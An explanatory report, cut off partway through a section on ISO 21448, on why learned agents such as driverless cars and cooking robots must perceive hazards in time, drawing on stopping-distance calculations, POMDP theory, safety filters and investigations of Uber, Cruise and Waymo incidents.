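# Hazards that a learned agent must perceive before it can avoid them

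## What has to happen between a hazard and its avoidance?

A learned agent is a machine or program whose perception, decisions or both come from training on data. Driverless cars are the best-known example, but there are also robot arms that learn to cook and pour, and experimental aircraft that steer along a runway by camera. A hazard is a state or event that leads to harm unless the agent acts differently, such as a pedestrian on the road ahead or a pan about to overheat.

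An agent must perceive a hazard before it can avoid it. A car with excellent brakes and a sound rule for stopping in front of people can still hit a pedestrian if its cameras and trained models detect the person half a second too late, or not at all. Work on this problem is spread across several fields. Crash investigators reconstruct what a car's sensors recorded, and car makers follow ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when nothing on the vehicle is broken. Computer scientists study how to act without knowing the true state of the world, and roboticists have begun to write safety rules that use a network's learned descriptions of the world.

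### From the pedestrian to the brake

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) divides a learned agent's work into four steps, which are sensing, perceiving, choosing and executing. When a pedestrian steps onto the road 60 m ahead of a car, a physical signal has to travel from her to the car. Daylight reflects off her coat into a camera lens, and pulses from a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) bounce back from her. The sensors turn these signals into a reading, such as a grid of brightness values or a cloud of points. The reading doesn't include the label "pedestrian", so a trained neural network has to supply it. The network's output, called the percept, might be "person, 60 m, walking left".

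Percepts arrive many times a second and do not always agree. The agent therefore needs a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible true states, given everything it has observed and done so far. It uses that belief to choose an action, such as braking, and then carries it out.

Deployed systems separate these steps less neatly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the software of a driverless taxi fleet. One network fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs a list of objects and embeddings, which are long rows of numbers with no fixed meaning for a human reader. Another network uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path for the car, and a separate onboard layer checks that path. Such a design need not include an explicit probability distribution, though the embeddings may carry much the same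 information.

### Perception has a deadline

How early must the car detect the pedestrian? Let it travel at speed v, and let t be the delay between the moment when she first becomes detectable and the moment when the brakes bite. In that time the car covers a distance of v t. It then slows at a constant rate a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so braking adds v²/(2a). The required detection distance is the sum:

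d = v t + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², the car travels 10 m before the brakes act and 28.6 m afterwards, about 39 m in all. It stops just in front of the pedestrian if it detects her from that distance, which is 1.9 s away at its original speed. If it detects her at 30 m, less than half a second later, it is still moving at 11 m/s (39 km/h) when it reaches her.

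Both assumptions are ordinary. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, gives 0.5 s as the usual assumption for automated vehicles, enough time for at least 15 camera frames or 5 lidar frames. The US Federal Highway Administration's guide *Engineering and Technical Concepts* gives a braking rate of at least 0.7 g (just under 7 m/s²) for most cars in an emergency stop.

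Road engineers have long used the same calculation for human drivers, as in *Sight Distance*, a page of the Texas transport department's design rules. They allow 2.5 s for reaction, and FHWA assumes gentle braking at 0.35 g. A road designed for 45 mph (about 20 m/s) must therefore give drivers 360 feet (110 m) of clear view. A hill crest is too sharp if it hides the road any closer than that.

The distance is sensitive to both the delay and the road surface. For a car at 20 m/s, with FHWA's braking rates for snow and ice:

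| Delay before braking | Braking rate | Required detection distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7 m/s², dry road | 39 m |
| 2.5 s | 7 m/s², dry road | 79 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.22 g, snow | 103 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.15 g, ice | 146 m |

Regulators have written such distances into law. UNECE, the United Nations body behind many national vehicle rules, requires an automated lane-keeping system to detect at least 46 m ahead if its top speed is 60 km/h, and 150 m ahead if it is 130 km/h. The required distances assume braking at 5 m/s². At 70 km/h and above, they are within 3 m of those the formula gives with a half-second delay. UNECE also acknowledges that no car can brake that hard on a slippery road, and requires the system to slow down to suit its actual detection range and grip.

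Purpose-built software can respond within half a second. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports an end-to-end delay of 277 ms for a student-built autonomous race car, compared with 600 to 700 ms for typical human drivers. General-purpose AI models are far slower. In *DrivingBench* (2026), a test in which such models drove a real Toyota Corolla, the median time from a model's previous tool call to its next motion command ranged from 4.9 s for Astra to 22.2 s for Fable. The car kept rolling while a command was in force, so with Astra it had typically driven about 4 m since the camera took the last image the model had received. At 20 m/s, a car would travel 98 m during a 4.9 s delay before it began to brake.

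The formula describes one stop in a straight line, where every extra tenth of a second of delay at 20 m/s adds 2 m to the stopping distance. Delay can do much more harm when a model steers continuously. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added artificial delay to learned driving models. With up to 100 ms of added delay, the models completed at least 91% of their routes. At 200 ms they completed at most 8%, and collision rates reached 83 to 100%. Performance dropped sharply at around 150 ms, well below the half second that the stopping calculation allows.

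Recognition time counts towards t like any other delay. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) treats the time a perception module needs to detect and classify an object as the vehicle's reaction time, and notes that an attacker can lengthen this time by interfering with the module. A network may therefore classify a hazard correctly but too late for the vehicle to avoid it.

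### Four places where the information is lost

The fact that a pedestrian is there can drop out of the chain at four points.

In occlusion, something blocks the line of sight, so no signal from the hazard reaches the sensor. If a parked van hides a pedestrian, for example, the camera records the scene in front of it accurately, but the image shows only the van.

Aliasing means that two different states, one safe and one dangerous, look the same to the agent. It can happen in the observation itself. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. A colour camera records heat poorly. The robot that worked from colour images alone failed to lift the pan in time in 85% of trials, while the one that also had an infrared camera succeeded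 in all 20. Overheated wax had often visibly melted, but this difference was too faint or came too late to help.

The same confusion can arise when the agent encodes its observation. Many learned agents contain an encoder, a network that compresses an observation into a much shorter list of numbers called the latent, and the rest of the agent receives only the latent. A distant pedestrian covers few pixels, and if training did not reward the encoder for preserving them, an empty road and an occupied one can produce the same latent. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point to a cause. A world model is a learned model that predicts how the latent changes under each action. Its encoder is trained on predicting the next latent, and it can do that well while discarding features that matter for control.

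The remaining failure is misclassification, in which the sensor registers the hazard but the trained model mislabels it. Scarbro and Mangal give the example of an aircraft that must follow a runway centreline by camera. When the network misjudges the aircraft's position, the controller steers in a way that would be correct for the estimated position, not the actual one.

A better network can repair a lossy latent or a wrong label, because the evidence is still in the sensor reading and better training can extract it, but it cannot repair occlusion or aliasing in the observation. If the road with a hidden pedestrian and the road without one produce identical readings, every network gives the same output for both, because a network is a function of its input. Mootz and colleagues prove that a second encoder reading the same observation can recover what the first one dropped, but not what the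 observation lacks. To repair a lossy latent, the better network has to read the observation itself, because a better classifier on top of the old latent still lacks the information that the latent dropped.

A network can learn to slow down when a ball rolls out from behind a van, as human drivers do, because the ball is in the image and makes the two readings different. Where the readings are identical, training can teach the network only how often vans hide people. The remedies then lie outside the network: another sensor, another viewpoint, a memory of what was visible earlier, or a lower speed, which shortens the distance d until it fits within the stretch of road in view. In practice the distinction is not sharp, since a faint trace in the reading may be enough for one network and useless to another.

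### State, observation, belief and failure

The standard model of an agent that cannot see the true state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in
- A, the set of actions
- T, the probability of each next state, given the present state and action
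- R, the reward for each action in each state
- Ω, the set of possible observations
- O, the probability of each observation, given the action and the state it led to

The first four parts alone make up an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent always knows the state. Kaelbling and colleagues write that such an agent has "complete and perfect perceptual abilities".

Their example is a corridor of four squares. Square 3 is the goal and looks distinctive; squares 1, 2 and 4 look the same. A robot can move east or west, and one time in ten it goes the wrong way. If it starts in one of the three plain squares without knowing which, its belief gives each a probability of one third. Suppose it moves east twice and does not see the goal either time. It sees the same image as at the start, but its belief has shifted to 0.100 for square 1, 0.164 for square 2 and 0.736 for square 4. The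 robot updates its belief after each step by applying Bayes' theorem to its latest action and observation.

Suppose this world also has a staircase beside square 4, so a robot that turns aside there falls. The failure set is the set of states in which the harm has happened, which here means the robot has fallen. A safety filter, usually called a shield in work on discrete models like this one, checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to failure. The three plain squares look the same, so a filter that uses only the current image must either forbid turning in all of them or allow it at the top of the stairs. A filter that uses the robot's belief about which square it is in can forbid the turn now, when the risk of a fall is 74%, and permit it later, when the robot has good evidence that it is elsewhere.

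A filter must act while the state is still recoverable, meaning that some backup policy can still keep the agent out of the failure set. If the backup policy is full braking, a car doing 20 m/s at 25 m from a pedestrian is already in an unrecoverable state, although it has not hit anyone, because stopping takes 28.6 m even with no delay. The detection distance is the boundary of recoverability for braking. At this speed, it is 29 m if the filter receives the true state instantly and 39 m if perception and brakes together take half a second.

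### Proofs about a state that the agent does not have

Control engineers can prove that certain safety filters work. A common tool is the control barrier function, a function h of the state that is negative only when the state is unsafe. The filter overrides any action that would push h below zero. For the car and a pedestrian standing still, h can be the gap between them minus the braking distance v²/(2a). Under full braking, both shrink at rate v, so h stays constant. A car that brakes fully before h falls below zero therefore stops short of her.

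The argument is correct, but it assumes the car knows the true gap, and the car has only images and a number that a network computed from them. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that classical filters of this type implicitly assume full perception of the environment. If the network misses the pedestrian and reports 200 m of empty road, that assumption fails, h comes out large and positive, the filter approves 20 m/s, and the car hits her. An extra layer that checks the planned path would have the same weakness if it relied on the same list of objects.

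Scarbro and Mangal explain that a shield, which filters an agent's actions, can assign permitted actions to each true state only if perception is perfect. Otherwise it has to assign them to each history of actions and observations, since the history is all the agent has. Their own method still starts from a proof about true states, but it permits an action only if the action is probably safe under every belief that fits the data.

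If engineers can bound the perception error, a margin may be enough. For example, if the estimated gap is never more than 3 m too long, subtracting 3 m from it makes the proof valid again. But this works only if the pedestrian appears in the estimate at all. In classical control, a designer lists the state variables, so the agent at least has a variable for each quantity it is unsure about. Kim and colleagues observe that a learned latent may not represent a quantity at all if the training observations never revealed it.

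*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs an extreme case of this, in which the learned model predicts the latent without error and the safety signal always reads safe while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. No monitor that reads only the latent and the control inputs can detect the failure, because a safe run and an unsafe run produce exactly the same values for both.

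## How have perception failures led to crashes?

After a crash, investigators can often tell which part of a car's software went wrong by comparing what the software recorded with what was on the road. A perception error is a mistake about what is there or where it is. A prediction error is a mistake about what an object will do next, and a decision error is a bad response to a situation the software had described correctly. One crash can involve all three, because each part of the software uses the output of the part before it.

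### Tempe, 2018: detected at 108 m, recognised as a danger at 22 m

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

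The sensors detected the woman early enough for the car to stop. Radar detected her 5.6 s before impact, when the car was about 108 m away, and lidar detected her 0.4 s later. The car was travelling at 44 mph, or just under 20 m/s. At that speed, with a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², it needed 38 m to stop, so the radar detected her at nearly three times the necessary distance.

What the software made of the detection changed again and again:

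| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
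| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still; partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

These changes mattered because the software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the positions where it had already been detected) and a goal that depended on its classification. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of following that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and disregarded it unless it was directly in the way. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the tracking history.

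At 4.2 s before impact, the software relabelled the woman as a vehicle, discarded her tracking history and predicted that she would stand still. The label lasted until 3.9 s, long enough to build up a little history, and the software then predicted that she was a vehicle driving along the next lane, parallel to the car. The label switched several times over the following second, then changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 s, and each change erased the history again. At 1.5 s she was labelled "other" once more and was partly in the car's lane, so the software planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking in. By 1.2 s that manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

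Uber's software never classified the woman it hit as a pedestrian. A correct label was not strictly necessary, because four seconds of positions would have shown something moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane. Nor would a correct label have guaranteed a correct prediction. The software gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crosswalk, and it could predict a crossing elsewhere only from the speed of someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The evidence suggests that unstable classification led to a dangerous error because the prediction method was fragile.

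When the warning came, 1.2 s before impact, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second, so reaching full force took 1.4 s. From 43 mph, the car would have covered 25 m while the braking built up and another 15 m before it stopped, about 40 m in all. Local police calculated that the car could have braked harder on that surface, at an average of 0.92 g. It would still have needed 21 m, and would have stopped just short of her only if the brakes had taken full effect at once. With the usual half-second delay, an ordinary emergency stop had to begin about 2 s before impact, when the software classified her as a bicycle staying in the next lane.

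### Braking that Uber had switched off

The car did not brake hard. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing, so it had programmed a one-second pause called action suppression. After detecting an emergency, the system held back its braking for that second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the pause began. If the collision was still avoidable after the pause, the car would brake up to its limits. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The alert came 0.2 s before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. These were decision failures, and better perception 1.2 s before impact would not have changed them.

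The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives two reasons. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each might misread the other's signals, and the brake module had no way to choose between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk and found that its system would have begun to brake 1.4 s before impact. In 17 of them, the car would have avoided her without a full stop, by slowing enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. These figures are optimistic because the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

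The operator was the last safeguard, but she had spent 34% of the drive looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again 6 s before impact, looked up about 1 s before it, and began to steer with 0.02 s left. She braked 0.7 s after the collision. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It reasoned that a system still under development will make mistakes, so the danger depends on the other safeguards in place.

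Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly at about 88 m, 4.5 s before the original impact, and would have started to brake more than 4 s before it. If so, the sensor readings already contained the information needed to recognize her. The test is limited because Uber ran it itself, on a case it already knew. The new version also differed in many ways, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better classification and how much from now keeping the tracking history when a label changed. Uber had also dropped action suppression and allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which cuts the stopping distance at 43 mph from 40 m to 30 m. It told investigators that false alarms had not increased, though by then it was testing at no more than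 25 mph.

### San Francisco, 2023: a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran into her and stopped. Its worst error came after this impact, when it set off again towards the side of the road with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

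Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's outside lawyers, explained the second movement in a technical report published in January 2024. The software was no longer tracking the woman accurately around the time of the impact, and it classified the frontal collision as a side collision. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over out of traffic after a side collision. If the software had classified the collision correctly, the car would have stayed where it was.

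Exponent found that a wide-angle camera on the left of the car showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify them or keep tracking them. This was a perception failure as this report uses the term, because the camera images contained evidence of a person and the software did not identify one.

The decision rule was also partly to blame, because it let the car move based on a single uncertain judgement about what it had hit, when the car had lost track of someone who had been right in front of it. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape along the door, and leaving a damaged car in a live lane is also risky. But Exponent observed that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month and changed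 the software so that they would remain stationary in a similar crash.

### School buses that Waymo's cars had already stopped for

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign on the side of the bus. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's inquiry, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta came out of a side street in September 2025 and stopped beside such a bus. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away down the other side.

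According to Waymo's recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars passed stopped school buses because they misjudged the situation, not because they failed to see the buses. The cars were yielding to the buses, but Waymo had also programmed them to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025, it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. With this software, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes judged that it was blocking the bus and should move on. The error began in prediction and became dangerous because the rule against blocking a bus outranked the rule against passing one that is loading children.

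Waymo reversed that ranking in an update that reached every affected car by 17 November 2025, and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), which NHTSA official Tanya Topka sent to Waymo on 24 November, cites 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district. Five of the district's incidents happened in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the road.

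*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 that shows why reversing the two rules could not be a complete remedy. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It then asked a remote assistant, a person Waymo employs to advise its cars, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

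This time the mistake was a recognition error by a human remote assistant. The software evidently had enough evidence to stop and ask whether the school bus's signals were on, but not enough to answer the question itself. A rule that keeps the car stopped whenever a school bus has its signals on does not help if the car is wrongly told that they are off. Remote assistance adds a second observer, but if the car always accepts that observer's answer, it is only as safe as the weaker of the two. Five human drivers at the scene also passed the bus.

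On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether a software update installed under a recall had worked. Most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, as Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also examine what caused the later incidents. It has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

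The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the remedy was complete, and the agency's first inquiry stayed open for almost a year afterwards. Most incidents could therefore fall in the longer period even if the cars passed buses less often per mile. The count does show that the update did not end the problem, and the January incident shows at least one reason why.

### Closed lanes, floodwater and police officers

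Waymo's other recalls of 2026 differ in what the cars had detected. In the clearest example of a missed signal, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed freeway ramp and entered construction zones on two days in April. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs.

About four weeks later, on 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo told NHTSA that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first fault, such as swerving into a closed lane to avoid a fast vehicle, is a poor decision and the second is a perception error, so Waymo's explanation leaves open whether perception failed. Its update addressed both by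 improving recognition of construction zones and giving them more weight against other hazards. The update also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, which is useful even when recognition is uncertain.

All the affected cars had the update by 29 June, but the incidents resumed. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that there were eight more involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None of these caused a collision or an injury, according to Waymo. One car also used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were deliberately holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew them from freeways across the country. This is its remedy for now, and it avoids the hazard without fixing the fault.

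On the same day, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars a second time because they might not stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand. At the end of November, it was still working on a remedy. The wording suggests that the cars stopped at first, as they had for the school buses. Stopping does not prove that the software understood the gesture. A car that detected only a person standing in the road would also have reason to stop, and might set off once the way looked clear.

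NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) contains Waymo's account of a clearer case from April. An empty taxi on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The sensors and classifier had at least detected a possible hazard, but the car responded too weakly. Perception may still have played some part, because the surface of a flood gives little indication of its depth. A car that cannot tell 10 cm of water from 60 cm faces the aliasing problem, and the safe response is to treat the water as deep. Waymo's interim remedy was again to keep its cars away, using weather restrictions and map changes.

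Older recalls show the same spread of causes. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) mentions one recall over inaccurate predictions of how a towed vehicle would move and another over how cars detected and responded to poles. None of these recalls involves occlusion, but NHTSA (2026) announces an inquiry into a Waymo car that struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica.

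### Glare, fog and dust

Perception can also fail at the sensors. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas with the driver-assistance software sold as Full Self-Driving. The agency had identified four crashes in which the software was in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of them killed a pedestrian. Investigators set out to determine whether the software can detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately.

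Glare can cause aliasing by washing out a camera image until an occupied road and an empty one look alike. The software can still detect that the image is bad and slow the car or hand control to the driver early enough. A crash in glare therefore suggests that the sensor reached its limit, and possibly that the software failed to detect this.

In the forward camera's video from Tempe, the woman became visible only about 2 s before impact, when the car was some 38 m away. That is almost exactly the required detection distance for its speed, which left no margin for uncertainty. Radar had detected her 70 m earlier. The NTSB cautioned that the road looked considerably brighter to investigators who visited at the same hour than it did on video.

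### What a good average can conceal

Despite these cases, the overall record is strong. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's own analysis, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Rivers notes that the company puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%. Such figures deserve more weight than a handful of alarming incidents in judging whether these cars make roads safer. Human drivers also miss signs and hit pedestrians, and investigators rarely have a sensor log to show why.

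An average over all miles is much weaker evidence about any particular hazard. Suppose that one mile in a thousand runs past a lane closure, and that the fleet's injury-crash rate on those miles is 50 times the human average. Those miles would add 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 to the fleet's overall rate, as a fraction of the human rate. If the rate on all other miles were 0.13, the total would be about 0.18, which matches the 82% reduction that Waymo reports. Apart from Waymo's figure, these numbers are invented, but they show that a fleet can have an excellent average and still perform terribly in a rare condition. To find that condition, engineers have to count it separately. Car safety engineers call a specific condition that sets off dangerous behaviour a triggering condition.

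Most of the incidents in the recalls are also missing from the average. A count of injury crashes excludes cars that pass a loading school bus without touching anyone or drive through a construction zone while the workers are elsewhere. In these incidents, the car failed to avoid a hazard but happened to cause no harm. If someone records them, they can reveal a defect long before the crash figures do. In Austin the evidence came largely from the school district, whose buses carry cameras, and NHTSA opened its inquiry because of a media report about a single event in Atlanta.

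A large fleet, by contrast, makes rare errors easier to find. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened that inquiry, and the agency inferred from the mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before. All the cars run nearly the same software, so if one makes an error at a school bus, the others are liable to repeat it. The August 2025 release introduced a new fault into thousands of cars within weeks, while the average still came mostly from miles that earlier versions had driven.

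### Tests that separate recognition from action

Crash records are limited as evidence about causes because nobody can rerun a real crash with the correct label in place of the wrong one. People outside the company may therefore never resolve an ambiguity like Waymo's "and/or". In a simulator, researchers can rerun the crash with the label corrected. They can also ask an agent whether it sees a hazard and separately observe what it does, or tell it about the hazard. If the agent acts safely once told, the original problem was recognition. If it still doesn't, the problem lies in its decisions.

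Household robots are a convenient subject because kitchens contain many small hazards and general-purpose models can now plan chores. *IS-Bench* (2025) tests agents driven by vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, in 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 safety risks. Some of the risks arise only from the agent's own actions. For example, a stove is harmless until the robot turns it on, and the robot must turn it off afterwards. The benchmark therefore checks whether the agent takes each precaution at the right time, before or after the risky step. A test that checked only the room's final state would pass a robot that left a cloth beside a lit burner and moved it later.

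Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and the Gemini 2.5 series, often failed to take the precautions. They did better when prompted to reason about safety during the task, but they then completed fewer tasks. The prompt added no information about the room, so missing sensor data cannot explain the failures it corrected. The result does not fully separate failures to recognize a hazard from failures to act on it, because a model that reasons about safety may look at the image more carefully as well as choose more cautiously. The drop in completed tasks resembles the trade-off that led Uber to suppress braking. An agent that reacts to more possible hazards also interrupts its work more often, and its designers have to decide how much interruption they will accept.

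## How does car safety practice treat hazards that arise without a fault?

Much of car safety engineering deals with parts that break and software that departs from its design. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for a car's electronics, covers these malfunctions. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a working camera can fail to show a pedestrian standing in front of a low sun, and the neural network that processes its images can miss her while computing exactly what its training led it to compute.

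### Why ISO 26262 leaves out the missed pedestrian

A malfunction is a departure from intended behaviour, so engineers can identify one only by comparing the system with its design. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) explains that the older standard assumes the intended function is safe and addresses faults, such as a broken camera cable, that make the car deviate from it. Suppose a manufacturer specifies and builds a detector that finds 99% of the pedestrians in a set of test images. When this detector misses someone on the road, it still meets its specification, so the miss is not a fault.

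ISO says that gaps such as a detector missing people need measures of their own, though it acknowledges that such a detector could be called badly designed, and therefore faulty. Engineers can correct a faulty program by making it match its specification. To deal with low sun, they may have to change the specification itself, the sensor, or the places where the car drives.

The two standards can also lead to different conclusions about the same event. Under ISO 26262, engineers grade the possible harm (S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters (E1 to E4), and how hard it is for someone to control the outcome (C0 to C3). Together these grades give a safety level from A to D or, for low risks, QM (quality management), which brings no special safety requirements. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*,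 Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) consider a hands-off driving feature that should work only on motorways but can switch on by mistake on a similar road nearby. They grade the event S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. In their account, ISO 21448 does not exempt rare events at this stage, and engineers must assess the remaining risk because severity and controllability are both above zero. The example is constructed, and they assume that this risk proves too high, but it shows how a perception component with no special safety requirements under ISO 26262 can still need close scrutiny under ISO 21448.

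### Insufficiencies, triggering conditions and targets

A functional insufficiency is a gap either in what engineers specified or in what the system can do. An insufficiency of specification is a wrong or incomplete requirement that contributes to dangerous behaviour. Uber's car in Tempe had one, because its design made no allowance for jaywalkers. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit with the same effect, such as a sensor's short range or a camera's inability to pick out a person against the sun. If nobody specified what the car should do when the sun dazzles its camera, the car also has an insufficiency of specification.

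These gaps do no harm until a triggering condition in the scenario activates them. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The triggering condition is a slower car ahead on a bend, which the radar detects late. For the dazzled camera, it is a low sun nearly in line with a pedestrian.

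In ISO 21448, a "hazard" is a source of harm that the car's own behaviour creates, such as driving on without braking. A pedestrian in the car's path is part of the scenario, though in the wider sense of the word the pedestrian is the hazard.

An acceptance criterion states what counts as the absence of unreasonable risk, for example a maximum accident rate per kilometre taken from traffic statistics. A validation target is a value that engineers can test to argue that the car meets the criterion, such as a number of hours of driving without dangerous behaviour.

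ISO defines unreasonable risk by society's moral concepts, so the limit can't be determined by calculation. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for choosing it, including that a new system should be at least as good as what it replaces and that its benefits should outweigh any new risks. These two principles can conflict. For example, a car that kills fewer people overall than human drivers do, but more pedestrians at sunrise, meets the second principle but fails the first at sunrise.

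### Four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Take a driverless car that relies on a camera and travels at 20 m/s. In ordinary daylight it detects a pedestrian at 60 m, well beyond the 39 m it needs to stop. With a low sun ahead it detects her only at 25 m, and it is still moving at 13.8 m/s (50 km/h) when it reaches her. These detection distances are imaginary, but they give each area an example:

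| Area | Known to the engineers? | Hazardous? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Pedestrian ahead at midday |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Pedestrian in front of a low sun |
| 3 | No | Yes | Higher sun reflecting off a wet road behind her |
| 4 | No | No | Low sun behind thin cloud, which nobody has tried but the camera can handle |

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the aim as reducing the risk from known dangerous scenarios (area 2) and unknown dangerous scenarios (area 3). Discovering a dangerous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and a successful design change then moves it to area 1 (known harmless scenarios). If engineers try a new scenario and find it harmless, it moves from area 4 (unknown harmless scenarios) to area 1.

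Scenarios can also become hazardous when the system changes. Waymo's August 2025 software release made some stops at school buses hazardous, apparently before the company knew it, which put them in area 3. The number of scenarios in each area means little, because engineers can divide "low sun" into any number of scenarios by the sun's angle, the road surface and the colour of the pedestrian's coat. The useful quantities are how often cars meet such conditions and how much harm follows.

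### Low sun, from specification to monitoring

The work starts with a specification (clause 5 of the standard) of what the function does, where it operates and what its components can do. The example car's operational design domain might be suburban roads in daylight at up to 20 m/s. "Daylight" includes the hour after sunrise, which the specification's writer may not have considered.

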